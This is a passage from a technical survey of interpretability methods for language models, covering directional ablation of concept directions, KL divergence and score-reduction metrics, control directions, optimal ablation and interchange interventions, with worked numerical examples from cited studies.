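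*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes this risk for a direction that separates political prompts from control prompts. If the two sets also differ in how much they involve mathematics or reasoning, the direction includes that difference, and projecting it out degrades abilities unrelated to politics. The paper's remedy is to collect activations for the abilities worth protecting and subtract the direction's projection onto their span. This works well if the overlap comes only from the choice of prompts, but if the model uses the same direction for the concept and for those abilities, the cleaned direction will miss part of the concept.

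Concept directions can overlap heavily. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), 20 directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.50. If $u$ and $w$ are unit directions with a cosine of 0.5, ablating $u$ turns $w$ into $w-0.5u$, whose projection onto $w$ is 0.75. So on a text that expresses only the concept for $w$, ablating $u$ lowers that concept's reading by a quarter.

For 20 directions with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, the mean of their unit vectors has a squared length of (1 + 19 × 0.5)/20, or about 0.53. A single common component therefore accounts for at least half of the unit vectors' squared length on average, and ablating any one direction removes part of that component.

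The researchers also tested whether this overlap explained their result. Removing one concept's direction had made the model give a particular answer less often, and the effect remained after they made that direction orthogonal to the other 19. The same check would work for most ablations.

### What the final rescaling does to an unusual activation

An ablation can also produce an activation unlike any that the later layers met in training, and the rescaling step can make this worse. Because zeroing a projection shortens the activation, the next rescaling amplifies whatever remains. If $\kappa$ is the cosine between the activation and the ablated direction, the amplification factor is

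$$\tau=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}$$

In the table's example, the cosine is 0.96 and the factor is 3.6, so rescaling turns (1.57, −5.38) into (5.6, −19.2). The second entry averaged 0 or 1 in natural activations and is now −19.2. The vector has its usual length again, but it points in a direction the model has never processed.

Even if the ablated direction has no effect of its own on the logits, the final rescaling multiplies them all by $\tau$, ignoring any constant terms. The variance approximation then gives

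$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12(\tau-1)^2\operatorname{Var}_p(z)$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a cosine of 0.6, $\tau$ is 1.25 and the exact divergence is 0.012 nats. The separation doesn't change if every activation grows by the same factor, because the distance between the classes and the spread within them grow together, so this change in output has nothing to do with the concept.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that projecting out a direction does not guarantee a meaningful activation. In one model it tested, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, the ablation produced nonsense.

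### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an internal value can harm a prediction:

- **Deletion:** the model loses information about the input that the original value carried.
- **Spoofing:** the new value feeds in misleading information. The model may treat the input as if it were a different one, or the value may contradict the rest of the activation, so that later layers compute something incoherent.

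One example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels. It relies entirely on one component and is always certain of the right label. Without the component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, which makes the KL divergence from its original output $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

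For directional ablation, any constant value of the projection deletes the same information, because the projection no longer depends on the prompt. If one constant causes more divergence than another, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore use the constant that causes the least, which they call optimal ablation. Applied to a direction, it sets the projection to

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_{x,c})\big]$$

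where $p_x$ is the intact model's distribution on prompt $x$, and $q_{x,c}$ is its distribution with the projection set to $c$.

A replacement drawn at random, independently of the prompt, can't have a lower expected divergence than the best of the fixed replacements, because its expected divergence is an average of theirs.

There is no general formula for the optimal constant. Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent. For small changes at the last layer, though, the variance approximation gives a useful picture. Write $V_x$ for the variance of $w_i\cdot u$ over the likely tokens on prompt $x$, which measures how sensitive the output is to the direction there. The mean divergence is then about $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_x[V_x(u\cdot h_x-c)^2]$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

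$$c^*\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[V_x\,(u\cdot h_x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[V_x]}$$

The constant that minimizes the mean divergence is an average of the projections, weighted by how sensitive the output is to the direction on each prompt. Suppose half the prompts have a projection of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.9, and the other half have a projection of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.1. The plain average is 0.2, but the optimal constant is 0.28. Replacing each projection with zero gives a mean divergence of about 0.0205 nats, compared with 0.0025 for the plain average and 0.0009 for the optimal constant. The concept score at the ablated layer is the same in all three cases.

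Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of the smallest GPT-2. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, so that little else changes.

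| Replacement value | Optimal ablation's divergence as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

So for a typical component, the choice of replacement value accounted for about 89 per cent of the divergence from zeroing and 67 per cent of the divergence from using the average. These figures are for whole components on one narrow task, and a concept direction may behave differently. But they are large enough that any divergence measured with only one replacement value is hard to interpret.

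Optimal ablation can still leave some spoofing, because a component that normally carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also acknowledge that optimal ablation may draw on mechanisms the intact model did not use for the task. A small divergence therefore means that the model can work without the information, not necessarily that the intact model didn't use it.

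### When unnatural activations mislead

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common kinds of intervention, including one that shifts activations along a difference in means. All three pushed activations away from their natural distribution. Some departures are harmless, so the researchers don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

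A departure from naturally occurring activations doesn't undermine most claims if later layers ignore the directions that changed. It can also be harmless if later layers use a value only coarsely. Suppose a layer responds only to whether a value is positive, and the value is normally 3 when some other concept is strongly present and 1 when it is weak. Changing the 3 to 1 while that concept is strongly present creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

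The harmful cases involve "hidden pathways", parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under the intervention. A small network illustrates this. Three units each compute a weighted sum of a four-entry activation and output zero if the sum is negative. The network chooses class A if the units' total is above zero and class B otherwise. Adding the difference in means to the two class B activations switches both to class A, as intended. For one of them, however, the total comes entirely from a unit that outputs zero on every natural input. In that case the intervention works through a mechanism the network never normally uses, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the direction controls the class.

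Directional ablation can make the same network misclassify an input. Removing the difference in means from the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0.33, 0.33, 1, 0.67). The first unit, which outputs 0 on all natural class B inputs, now outputs 0.17, and the network chooses class A. In Li and Janson's terms, this is spoofing, because the ablation has made one kind of input look like the other.

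Grant and colleagues also show that an intervention can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of their network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 before the network can choose a third class, C. After the intervention, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss the problem, and testing every context isn't feasible. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations and trying it in varied contexts, but they have no reliable way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Their examples of harm come from small, hand-built networks, so it isn't clear how often such harm occurs in language models.

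Li and Janson's criterion is whether a replacement activation gives the model misleading information. They would not treat an unnatural activation as a problem in itself. A network's activations nearly determine one another, so changing almost any one of them creates a combination that never occurs in training. A natural activation can also mislead the model if it belongs to a different input. Their criterion seems better than naturalness, although it is harder to measure.

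### A score that rises in GPT-2

Henry found that ablating concept directions near the last layer often raised the score in two models. The separation at the final layer increased for 12 of 17 concepts in the smallest GPT-2 and 10 of 17 in GPT-2 medium, but for none in the other 27 models.

Henry has not established why the smallest GPT-2 has this problem, but depth alone can't explain it. The model has only 12 layers, so an ablation near the end might disrupt its preparation for the unembedding. However, GPT-2 medium has the same problem with 24 layers, while OPT-125m and Pythia-160m have 12 layers and don't.

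The formula for separation shows one way this could happen. The score is a distance divided by a spread, so it rises if an ablation removes a larger fraction of the spread than of the distance. If the ablated direction accounts for 60 per cent of the variance within the classes and 20 per cent of the squared distance between them, removing it raises the score by about 41 per cent. A few entries dominate the geometry of GPT-2's activations, which makes this explanation at least plausible, but nobody has tested it on these ablations. As in his other ablations, Henry measured only the separation, not the output.

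### Why changed wording is weak evidence

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering when a request is mildly at odds with common values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted a direction for this behaviour on 50 prompts and ablated it at all 80 layers while the model responded to 50 others. It then swapped the two sets and repeated the test, with a random direction as a control in both runs. The table gives counts out of 50.

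| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, intact model | 21 | 23 |
| Clarifying questions, fitted direction ablated | 9 | 5 |
| Clarifying questions, random direction ablated | 19 | 23 |
| Responses with changed text, fitted direction ablated | 50 | 50 |
| Responses with changed text, random direction ablated | 42 | 44 |

Ablating the random direction changed the text of most responses but hardly affected the behaviour. In the second run, no response changed category. Ablating the two directions changed the wording of similar numbers of responses (50 against 42 or 44) but had clearly different effects on the number of clarifying questions.

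Wording changes so easily because the experiment used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.399. Raising the second token's logit by 0.01 makes it the most likely one, although the KL divergence is only about 0.00001 nats. The model then writes a different word and generates the rest of the response from the changed text. If each token had a 0.9 per cent chance of such a switch, about 84 per cent of 200-token responses would change somewhere.

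Many of these changes could be as minor as "glad" in place of "happy". The study doesn't report a KL divergence. Measuring it on a fixed text would have shown how far the random direction moved the model's probabilities.

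## Which comparisons make the two numbers interpretable?

A score reduction of 66 per cent or a divergence of 0.05 nats is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure gives when it removes something other than the concept. Removing a random direction is the easiest comparison to make, but also the weakest.

### Random directions

For 472 combinations of concept and model, Henry drew ten directions uniformly at random and ablated each one at the same layer as the concept direction. He then measured the separation at the final layer. Ablating the random directions reduced it by 0.07 per cent on average, compared with 66.3 per cent for the concept directions. In every combination, ablating the concept direction reduced the separation more than ablating any of the ten random ones. However, Henry had left out 21 combinations in which ablating the concept direction didn't reduce the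 separation. Counting those as failures gives a success rate of 96 per cent.

This rules out the possibility that removing any direction at all would destroy the separation, but hardly anything else. Random directions do so little because of simple geometry. Take a model whose activations have $d$ entries, a fixed unit vector $u$, and $d-1$ further unit vectors at right angles to $u$ and to each other. The squared projections of a random unit vector $r$ onto these $d$ axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages the same amount:

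$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r\cdot u)^2\right]=\frac1d$$

For $d$ = 4,096, $1/d$ is 0.024 per cent. If $u$ is the difference in means, ablating $r$ removes on average that share of the squared distance between the class averages. Across Henry's models, $1/d$ ranges from 0.020 to 0.195 per cent, and each model's random reduction was within a factor of four of its own $1/d$.

The ratio of the two reductions is a misleading measure of how effective the concept direction is, because it grows with the width of the model even if the direction works equally well at every width. A reduction of 66.3 per cent is 340 times $1/d$ in a model of width 512 and 3,400 times $1/d$ in one of width 5,120. Henry's median ratio was 2,552, and doubling the width roughly doubled the ratio in his data. He once took a high ratio in the Gemma models as a sign that they encode concepts more precisely, but he has since dropped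 that interpretation.

Ten random directions are also too few for a significance test on a single combination. Even if the concept direction beats all ten, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random directions.

### Directions that change the activations as much

Random directions are an even weaker baseline for the KL divergence, because removing them barely changes the activations. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries and a length of 100, and its cosine with the concept direction is 0.2. Zeroing that direction moves the activation by 20, a squared distance of 400. Zeroing a random direction moves it by an average squared distance of 10,000/4,096, or about 2.4. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the squared distance, so zeroing the concept direction would cause about 160 times as much divergence even if later layers were equally sensitive to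 both directions.

Real activations make this problem worse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that they cluster near a dominant mean direction. A concept direction can line up with that mean, but a uniformly random direction almost never does.

A fairer control direction moves the activations as far as the concept direction does. If the ablation sets the projection to a value $c$, the mean squared movement is

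$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot h-c)^2\right]=\operatorname{Var}(u\cdot h)+(u\cdot\mu-c)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. When $c$ is the average projection, the last term vanishes, and the control only needs the same variance as the concept direction. When $c$ is zero, the control has to match the average projection too.

One way to find such directions is to sort the same sentences into two groups at random, take the difference in means, and repeat this many times. These differences tend to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. For example, suppose 10 of 4,096 entries have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, all uncorrelated. The variance along a uniformly random direction averages 1.2, but along a shuffled-label direction it averages about 20. The researcher can then keep the directions whose mean squared movement is close to that of the concept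 direction.

Subtracting the same amount along a random direction, which replaces $h$ with $h-(u\cdot h)\,r$, is a poor comparison. It moves the activation exactly as far, but usually makes it longer, while zeroing a projection makes it shorter. The next rescaling step therefore shrinks the activation instead of amplifying it, as it would after zeroing.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* shows why the size of the change could matter in practice. It compares ways of finding a concept vector by how much removing the vector lowers a probe's accuracy. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-3B, the drop was 30.0 per cent for the paper's own vectors, 22.8 per cent for cluster centres, and only 0.7 per cent for directions from a cross-layer sparse autoencoder. But cluster centres are averages of activations, and the paper's vectors are averages of slightly altered activations,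 so both probably contain much of the shared mean. The autoencoder directions come from its encoder weights, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found to be nearly at right angles to the mean. Removing the shared mean shifts every input to the already trained probe in much the same way, which can push most sentences to one side of its threshold regardless of their content.

So part of the difference may come from how much each method removes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking reversed for news topics in BERT, where the cross-layer autoencoder lowered accuracy by 55.2 per cent and the paper's vectors lowered it by 13.0 per cent. A control with the same mean squared movement could settle the question, but the paper's random direction can't, because it removes almost nothing.

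In their random control for BERT, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of directions as in the concept removal, but chose them at random. Matching the number is essential when a method removes many dimensions, but it doesn't ensure that both deletions move the activations equally far.

### Directions for other concepts

A direction can change activations a lot and pass every random control, yet still encode something broader than the concept. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, which audits AI models, points out that a direction carrying all the information in an activation would get a perfect score on a test of the target concept alone. The remedy is to also measure the direction's effect on unrelated concepts.

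Fabien tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. After a gender direction is removed, the model should no longer prefer "her" to "his" after a sentence about a woman, but it should still associate Republican states with red and France with Paris. Fabien compared directions from two methods. RLACE looks for a direction whose removal prevents a linear classifier from separating the classes. Fabien's own method looks for the direction along which swapping activations between a "her" sentence and a "his" sentence best swaps the model's predictions. At one layer, removing the RLACE direction hurt performance on the politics and fact tests slightly more than removing the direction from Fabien's method. Fabien later gave this result less weight because RLACE had given different results from run to run.

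With several concepts, a researcher can ablate each direction in turn and record every concept's score. Ablating a concept's own direction should lower its score much more than ablating the other directions does. When two directions are not at right angles, ablating one also affects the other concept's score. But if that score drops much more at a later layer than the cosine between the directions would explain, the model may compute one concept from the other, or both may depend on something in common.

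### New data, and data of a different kind

Testing a retrained probe on held-out sentences catches two errors. The concept score may drop only because the removal method guarantees it, or the direction may be estimated so badly that the concept is still readable after removal, as in Gemma-2-2b.

Held-out sentences often share a template with the ones used for fitting, so a direction may depend on the template. Fabien therefore also tested the gender directions on French sentences and on prompts such as "Arden loves to dance, but", where the model has to guess the pronoun. The directions from RLACE and Fabien's method carried over to some extent, while an ordinary probe direction did not. Fabien's method worked much less well on web text with the pronouns and names swapped automatically, although the difference in means still worked reasonably well there. Ablating the gender direction also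 did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

### Target and unrelated prompts

The KL divergence needs a separate comparison between prompts that involve the concept and prompts that don't. If it is large on both, the ablation has probably damaged the model more generally. If it is large only on prompts that involve the concept, the model seems to use the ablated direction for something close to the concept.

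Random web text is a poor source of unrelated prompts for a concept as common as negation unless the researcher first filters out the passages that contain negation. The target and unrelated prompts should also leave the intact model about equally uncertain about the next word, because the same logit shift causes much less divergence when the model is confident. If the target prompts allow many plausible next words and the unrelated ones have an obvious next word, the divergence will look specific to the concept even when the logit shifts are the same size everywhere.

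### Partial ablation

Instead of removing the whole deviation along the concept direction, a researcher can remove a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(u\cdot h-c)\,u$$

If $u$ is the difference in means, the distance between the class averages at the ablated layer falls by exactly the fraction $\alpha$. For small shifts, the divergence grows as $\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ halves the reduction in distance and cuts the divergence to a quarter.

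Comparing the divergence at half and full strength can reveal effects that a single full-strength measurement can't show. If the divergence at full strength is far more than the expected four times the divergence at half strength, the last part of the ablation may be pushing activations into states that the later layers rarely receive. If it is much less than four times, the concept's words may already have lost nearly all their probability, leaving little to remove.

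A retrained probe's score is unsuitable for this test. After a half-strength ablation, the probe can double its weight along $u$ and detect the concept as well as before. At the ablated layer, its score therefore stays the same until $\alpha$ reaches 1, then drops suddenly. Separation and output scores don't have this problem.

When a concept is spread over many components, the researcher can instead vary how many of them to remove. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) represents concepts by groups of raw activation entries rather than by learned directions. Subtracting one group had almost no effect, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the groups don't matter. But removing enough groups together erased a concept as cleanly as removing the features of a trained sparse autoencoder did, and more cleanly at the largest number tested.

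### Equal depth and an equal number of layers

One set of layers can look better than another merely because its layers are later or because it has more of them. Henry's work shows unusually clearly how much these two factors can distort a result.

He had proposed ablating at what he calls the handoff layer, the first layer after a stretch of layers over which a concept forms, or the model's last layer if the stretch runs to the end. A concept usually forms over more than one stretch, so it has several handoff layers, and he ablated at all of them together. To check whether these layers were special, he compared them with a control layer. Ablation worked much better at the handoff layers. He then noticed that he had used only one control layer, matched in depth to only the shallowest handoff layer, so he repeated the comparison with one control layer for each handoff layer.

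| | Original control | Corrected control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ablated layers | 2.57 on average against 1 | Equal |
| Average depth, as a share of the model | 0.64 against 0.36 | Matched as closely as possible |
| Combinations in which the handoff layers won | 361 of 382 (94.5%) | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |
| Average advantage, in percentage points of separation | 41.9 | −5.7 |

A rate of 53.3 per cent is about what chance would give (p = 0.456 in a test across the 29 models). The average is negative mainly because of the two GPT-2 models in which ablation often raises the separation. Without them, the average is +1.9 points. Henry also tried eight combinations of which models to leave out and how to average the rest. Only one gave a significant advantage, and he withdrew the claim.

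The corrected control is imperfect because a concept's last stretch always ends at the final layer, leaving no later layer to compare it with. In 453 of the 493 combinations, at least one control layer had to come from inside a stretch. Still, almost all of a 42-point advantage came from ablating more layers and deeper ones.

He also compared the handoff layers with randomly placed windows of the same width in 13 models, and the handoff layers did better in 76.5% of 221 combinations. But random windows can lie at any depth, so a bias toward late layers could explain much of this result too.

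### Suppression divided by divergence

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry proposed an experiment that combines the two measurements to find the best layer for an ablation:

1. Compute the concept's difference in means at every layer.
2. Ablate it at one layer at a time, using that layer's own direction.
3. Measure how often the ablation suppresses the behaviour on target prompts, and how large the KL divergence from the intact model is on unrelated prompts.
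4. Divide the suppression rate by the divergence, and plot the ratio against the layer.

Before running the analysis, he predicted that the ratio would be highest in the middle of the range where the concept forms. Presumably an earlier ablation would come before the model had built the concept, and a later one would come after the model had already used it.

The prediction failed. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the concept direction persisted through all the later layers, so ablation suppressed the concept about equally well at any of them. The damage to other capabilities was lowest at late layers. Because the numerator was nearly constant, the denominator alone determined the best layer, and the ratio was higher at late layers than at middle ones. For instance, if suppression is 60 per cent at both layer 12 and layer 22, and the divergence is 0.02 nats at layer 12 and 0.005 at layer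 22, the ratio rises from 30 to 120 although ablation removes the concept no better.

Henry suggests that models differ in how they encode concepts. In a redundant encoding, the direction persists across many layers, so the choice of layer hardly matters. The choice matters more in a sparse encoding, which he attributes to the Qwen and Gemma models, because the signal is concentrated at particular layers. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the redundant models in his sample are also the older ones, so some other difference between generations could be responsible. The Gemma results are also hard to interpret because the directions were poorly estimated. And he hasn't shown that one can tell which encoding a model has before ablating anything.

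The evidence against the prediction also measures suppression mostly as a fall in separation. Only a pilot tested behaviour, by ablating a single layer and measuring the effect on next-token predictions. In 27 of 28 models, the effect was specific to the concept direction. But ablating the layer where the concept separates best did not work significantly better than ablating a matched control layer. So the pilot gives some support to the directions but none to the choice of layer. Henry calls the pilot the one available test that isn't partly circular, because his other tests choose layers by their separation and then measure how much separation the ablation removes.

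### Why a ratio misleads

Even in a well-run version of the experiment, small differences in KL divergence can greatly change the ratio when the divergence is close to zero. An ablation that lowers the concept score by 90 per cent and causes 0.001 nats of divergence has a ratio of 900. One that lowers the score by 95 per cent and causes 0.01 nats has a ratio of 95. The first looks nearly ten times as good, although it removes less of the concept and both divergences may be negligible. By Pinsker's inequality, neither ablation can change a next-token probability by more than about 7 percentage points. The difference could matter over a long response, but readers can't tell from the ratio whether it does.

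The ratio also rewards doing less. If the score reduction at full strength is $R$ and the divergence is $D$, then at strength $\alpha$ they are roughly $\alpha R$ and $\alpha^2D$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{\alpha R}{\alpha^2 D}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{R}{D}$$

The ratio of concept-score reduction to KL divergence grows without limit as the ablation gets weaker. At a tenth of its strength, the ablation with a ratio of 95 would lower the score by 9.5 per cent and produce a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, giving a ratio of 950. Anyone who chose the strength by maximizing the ratio would hardly ablate at all.

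Counting successes above a threshold and dividing the counts doesn't avoid the problem, because the ratio depends on the threshold. In the companion validation paper that Henry cites, ablation removed at least 20 percentage points of separation in 98 per cent of the weakest stretches, but in only 28 per cent of layers far from any peak in separation. The ratio between the two rates was about 1.7 at a threshold of 5 points and about 20 at a threshold of 50.

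Adding the two measurements instead of dividing them also has problems. Fabien searched for gender directions in GPT-2 XL by minimizing the sum of the model's preference for the right pronoun and the divergence on unrelated text. These directions always did worse on new sentences than those from the swapping method. Fabien suspects that the sum carried too little information, and that the search could lower it by making a few correct answers extremely unlikely rather than by reducing the preference in general.

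Plotting both numbers is better, with the divergence on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the score reduction on the vertical axis. Ablating a direction by different amounts gives a curve for that direction. If one curve is higher at every divergence, its direction removes more of the concept for the same change in output. If the curves cross, the better direction depends on how much divergence is acceptable, so no single number can rank them. Plotting the divergence separately for target and unrelated prompts distinguishes the model's use of the concept from the ablation's side effects.

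### A complete report

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher studies negation in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, using 1,000 matched pairs of sentences. She computes the difference in means from 600 pairs, trains probes on 200 and tests them on the other 200. She ablates at layer 14, at every token position, by setting the projection to its average over ordinary text.

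She measures the effect on the output with 300 prompts whose next word depends on negation and 300 without negation. The intact model is about equally uncertain on the two sets. She computes the KL divergence after the last token of each prompt, with the intact model's distribution first, over the full vocabulary at temperature 1. For the control directions, the table gives the highest value in each column.

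| Ablated direction | Separation lost at the final layer | Mean divergence, target prompts (nats) | Mean divergence, unrelated prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, half strength | 37% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Negation, full strength | 72% | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| 19 uniformly random directions | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| 19 directions with matched movement | 4% | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 5 other concepts | 9% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
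| Negation, at layer 13 instead of 14 | 70% | 0.058 | 0.004 |

She also reports that the 95th percentile of the divergence on target prompts is 0.26 nats, so the effect is much larger on some prompts than on most. When a probe is retrained on the ablated final-layer activations, its AUC on the test pairs falls from 0.99 to 0.71, a loss of 57 per cent of its margin above chance.

The negation direction looks about 150 times as important to the output as the uniformly random directions, but only about seven times as important as the matched directions, which is the more reliable figure. On unrelated prompts, ablating it causes no more divergence than ablating the worst of the matched directions, so its side effects are no greater than expected from a change of that size. Doubling the ablation strength multiplies the divergence on target prompts by 3.8, close to the fourfold increase expected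 for small shifts, so there is no sign that the ablation pushes the model into an unusual state.

The retrained probe shows that a lot of information about negation remains at the final layer, either because the ablation missed some of it or because later layers rebuilt it. The result for layer 13 is almost the same as for layer 14, so she has no grounds for claiming that layer 14 is where the model represents negation.

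## What does each metric establish about a representation?

A natural summary of the invented negation study, "this direction represents negation", could mean any of six things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What score reduction shows | What KL divergence shows | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read here | Nothing beyond the intact score, which must be above chance | Nothing | A probe tested on new sentences |
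| This direction carries the concept | A large fall for a retrained probe supports it, but a small fall may only mean that another copy exists | Nothing | Classifying new sentences by their projection onto this direction alone |
| The output depends on this direction | Nothing, unless the score comes from the output | A clear divergence shows it for the replacement value used, but a small one doesn't rule it out | Other replacement values, and later layers held to their intact contributions |
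| The output depends on it because of the concept | A fall in this concept's output score, but not in others, supports it | A larger divergence on target prompts than on unrelated ones supports it | Swapping the projection between inputs that differ only in the concept |
| Nothing else carries the concept | A retrained linear probe at chance rules out linear copies in the activations tested | Nothing | Nonlinear probes, other token positions and other layers |
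| Adding the direction produces the concept | Nothing | Nothing | Adding it to prompts without the concept and scoring the text |

The negation study gives good evidence that the model's output depends on the direction it removed. It also gives some evidence that this is because the direction represents negation, since the output on unrelated prompts hardly changed. But it doesn't show that only this direction carries negation, because a retrained probe could still detect negation after the removal. The study also didn't test the effect of adding the direction.

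### Two common inferences

"The score fell and the KL divergence is small, so the model does not use the concept" relies on three premises:

1. The score fell, so the ablation removed the information about the concept.
2. The divergence is small, so the predictions that might need the concept stayed the same.
3. If predictions stay the same without the information, the intact model was not using it.

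Careless measurement can undermine the first two premises, but a retrained probe and well-chosen target prompts can secure them. The premise that unchanged predictions mean an unused concept can fail even in a careful experiment, because self-repair can make up for the concept's removal. To secure this premise, the researcher has to fix later layers' contributions at their values from the intact model and show that the divergence is still small. It also helps to run the same procedure on a concept the model certainly uses, to show that the test can detect reliance. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the layer and prompts tested.

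"The KL divergence is large, so the concept is important" also has three premises:

1. The divergence is large, so the ablation changed the predictions.
2. The loss of the concept is what changed them.
3. A large change in the probabilities is one that matters.

The weak premise here is that losing the concept caused the change, since the ablation may also have deleted other concepts or produced an unnatural activation. Testing matched control directions, unrelated prompts and several replacement values can make those explanations less likely. Swapping the concept's value between inputs tests the premise more directly.

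A large KL divergence can also reflect an unimportant change. If the intact model gives "glad" a probability of 0.9 and "happy" 0.05, and the ablated model swaps these probabilities, the divergence is 2.46 nats, although the meaning is nearly the same. An output score for the task would show whether anything important changed.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) separately measure an intervention's completeness, which is how fully it changes the target property in the activations, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. They measure both with validation probes trained on unmodified activations from sentences not used to design the intervention.

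Suppose a property has $k$ possible values, and let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's probabilities for them after a removal. The ideal is the uniform distribution $U$, which favours no value. Completeness is then

$$c=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,U)$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the probe for grammatical number gives "singular" 0.9 and "plural" 0.1 after the removal, the distance from the uniform distribution is 0.4 and the completeness is 0.2. If an intervention instead inserts a different value, the ideal distribution gives that value a probability of 1, and completeness is 1 minus the distance from that distribution.

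Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for some other property before the intervention, $Q$, with those after it, $\hat Q$:

$$s=1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\hat Q,Q)}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest distance from $Q$ that is possible. If the probabilities go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2, $m$ is 0.8 and the selectivity is 0.75.

Canby and colleagues combine the two into a single reliability score, their harmonic mean $2cs/(c+s)$, which is 0.32 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an intervention that does nothing scores poorly even though it is perfectly selective.

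They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", hiding the verb. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The table gives results for four of the methods at the final layer, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
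|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Inserts the other number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Inserts the other number, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear insertion did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in the last three. The intact BERT model chose the right verb 98.6 per cent of the time, and more complete interventions generally reduced this accuracy more. Stronger settings also tended to be less selective. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), this trade-off matters because when a powerful intervention changes behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the target property or collateral damage was responsible.

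INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but INLP has a completeness of 0.33 and AlterRep 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that INLP scores lower because it removes the concept. Every English noun has a grammatical number, so an activation without one doesn't correspond to any sentence, and the validation probes weren't trained on anything like it.

The definition of completeness probably contributes too. Suppose that after a removal, the probe gives every sentence a 0.9 probability of being singular. It no longer distinguishes singular from plural, so its AUC is 0.5 and the score reduction above chance is 100 per cent, but completeness is only 0.2. If the probe reads only the ablated direction, setting the projection to a different constant could raise completeness to 1 without removing any more information. Canby and colleagues defend the uniform target by arguing that a model which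 has lost the information should not favour either value. That is reasonable, but it means completeness measures neutrality as well as removal.

Selectivity similarly covers only the properties for which someone has trained a probe, while KL divergence covers every effect that reaches the output, including the intended one. A perfect intervention on a concept the model relies on would have a selectivity of 1 and a large divergence.

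### Swapping activations between inputs

In Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, ablation tests whether a model uses a concept, but not how. If removing the subject's number from BERT's representations makes it pick the wrong verb form more often, then number matters, but the result is consistent with any mechanism that uses number.

Swapping activations between inputs can test a particular mechanism. The researcher first writes the mechanism down as a small causal model, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb". She then runs the network on one sentence but gives it the projection from another:

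$$h'=h+(u\cdot g-u\cdot h)\,u$$

$h$ is the first sentence's activation and $g$ is the second's. This intervention is directional ablation with the constant replaced by a value from a real input. If "the boy with the keys" receives the projection from "the boys with the keys", the causal model predicts that the verb will be "lock" instead of "locks", while there is no such specific prediction for an ablation.

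The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider a causal model that scores 100 per cent a faithful explanation under the swaps tested. Lower scores are the norm and justify less confidence.

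### A successful swap along an unused direction

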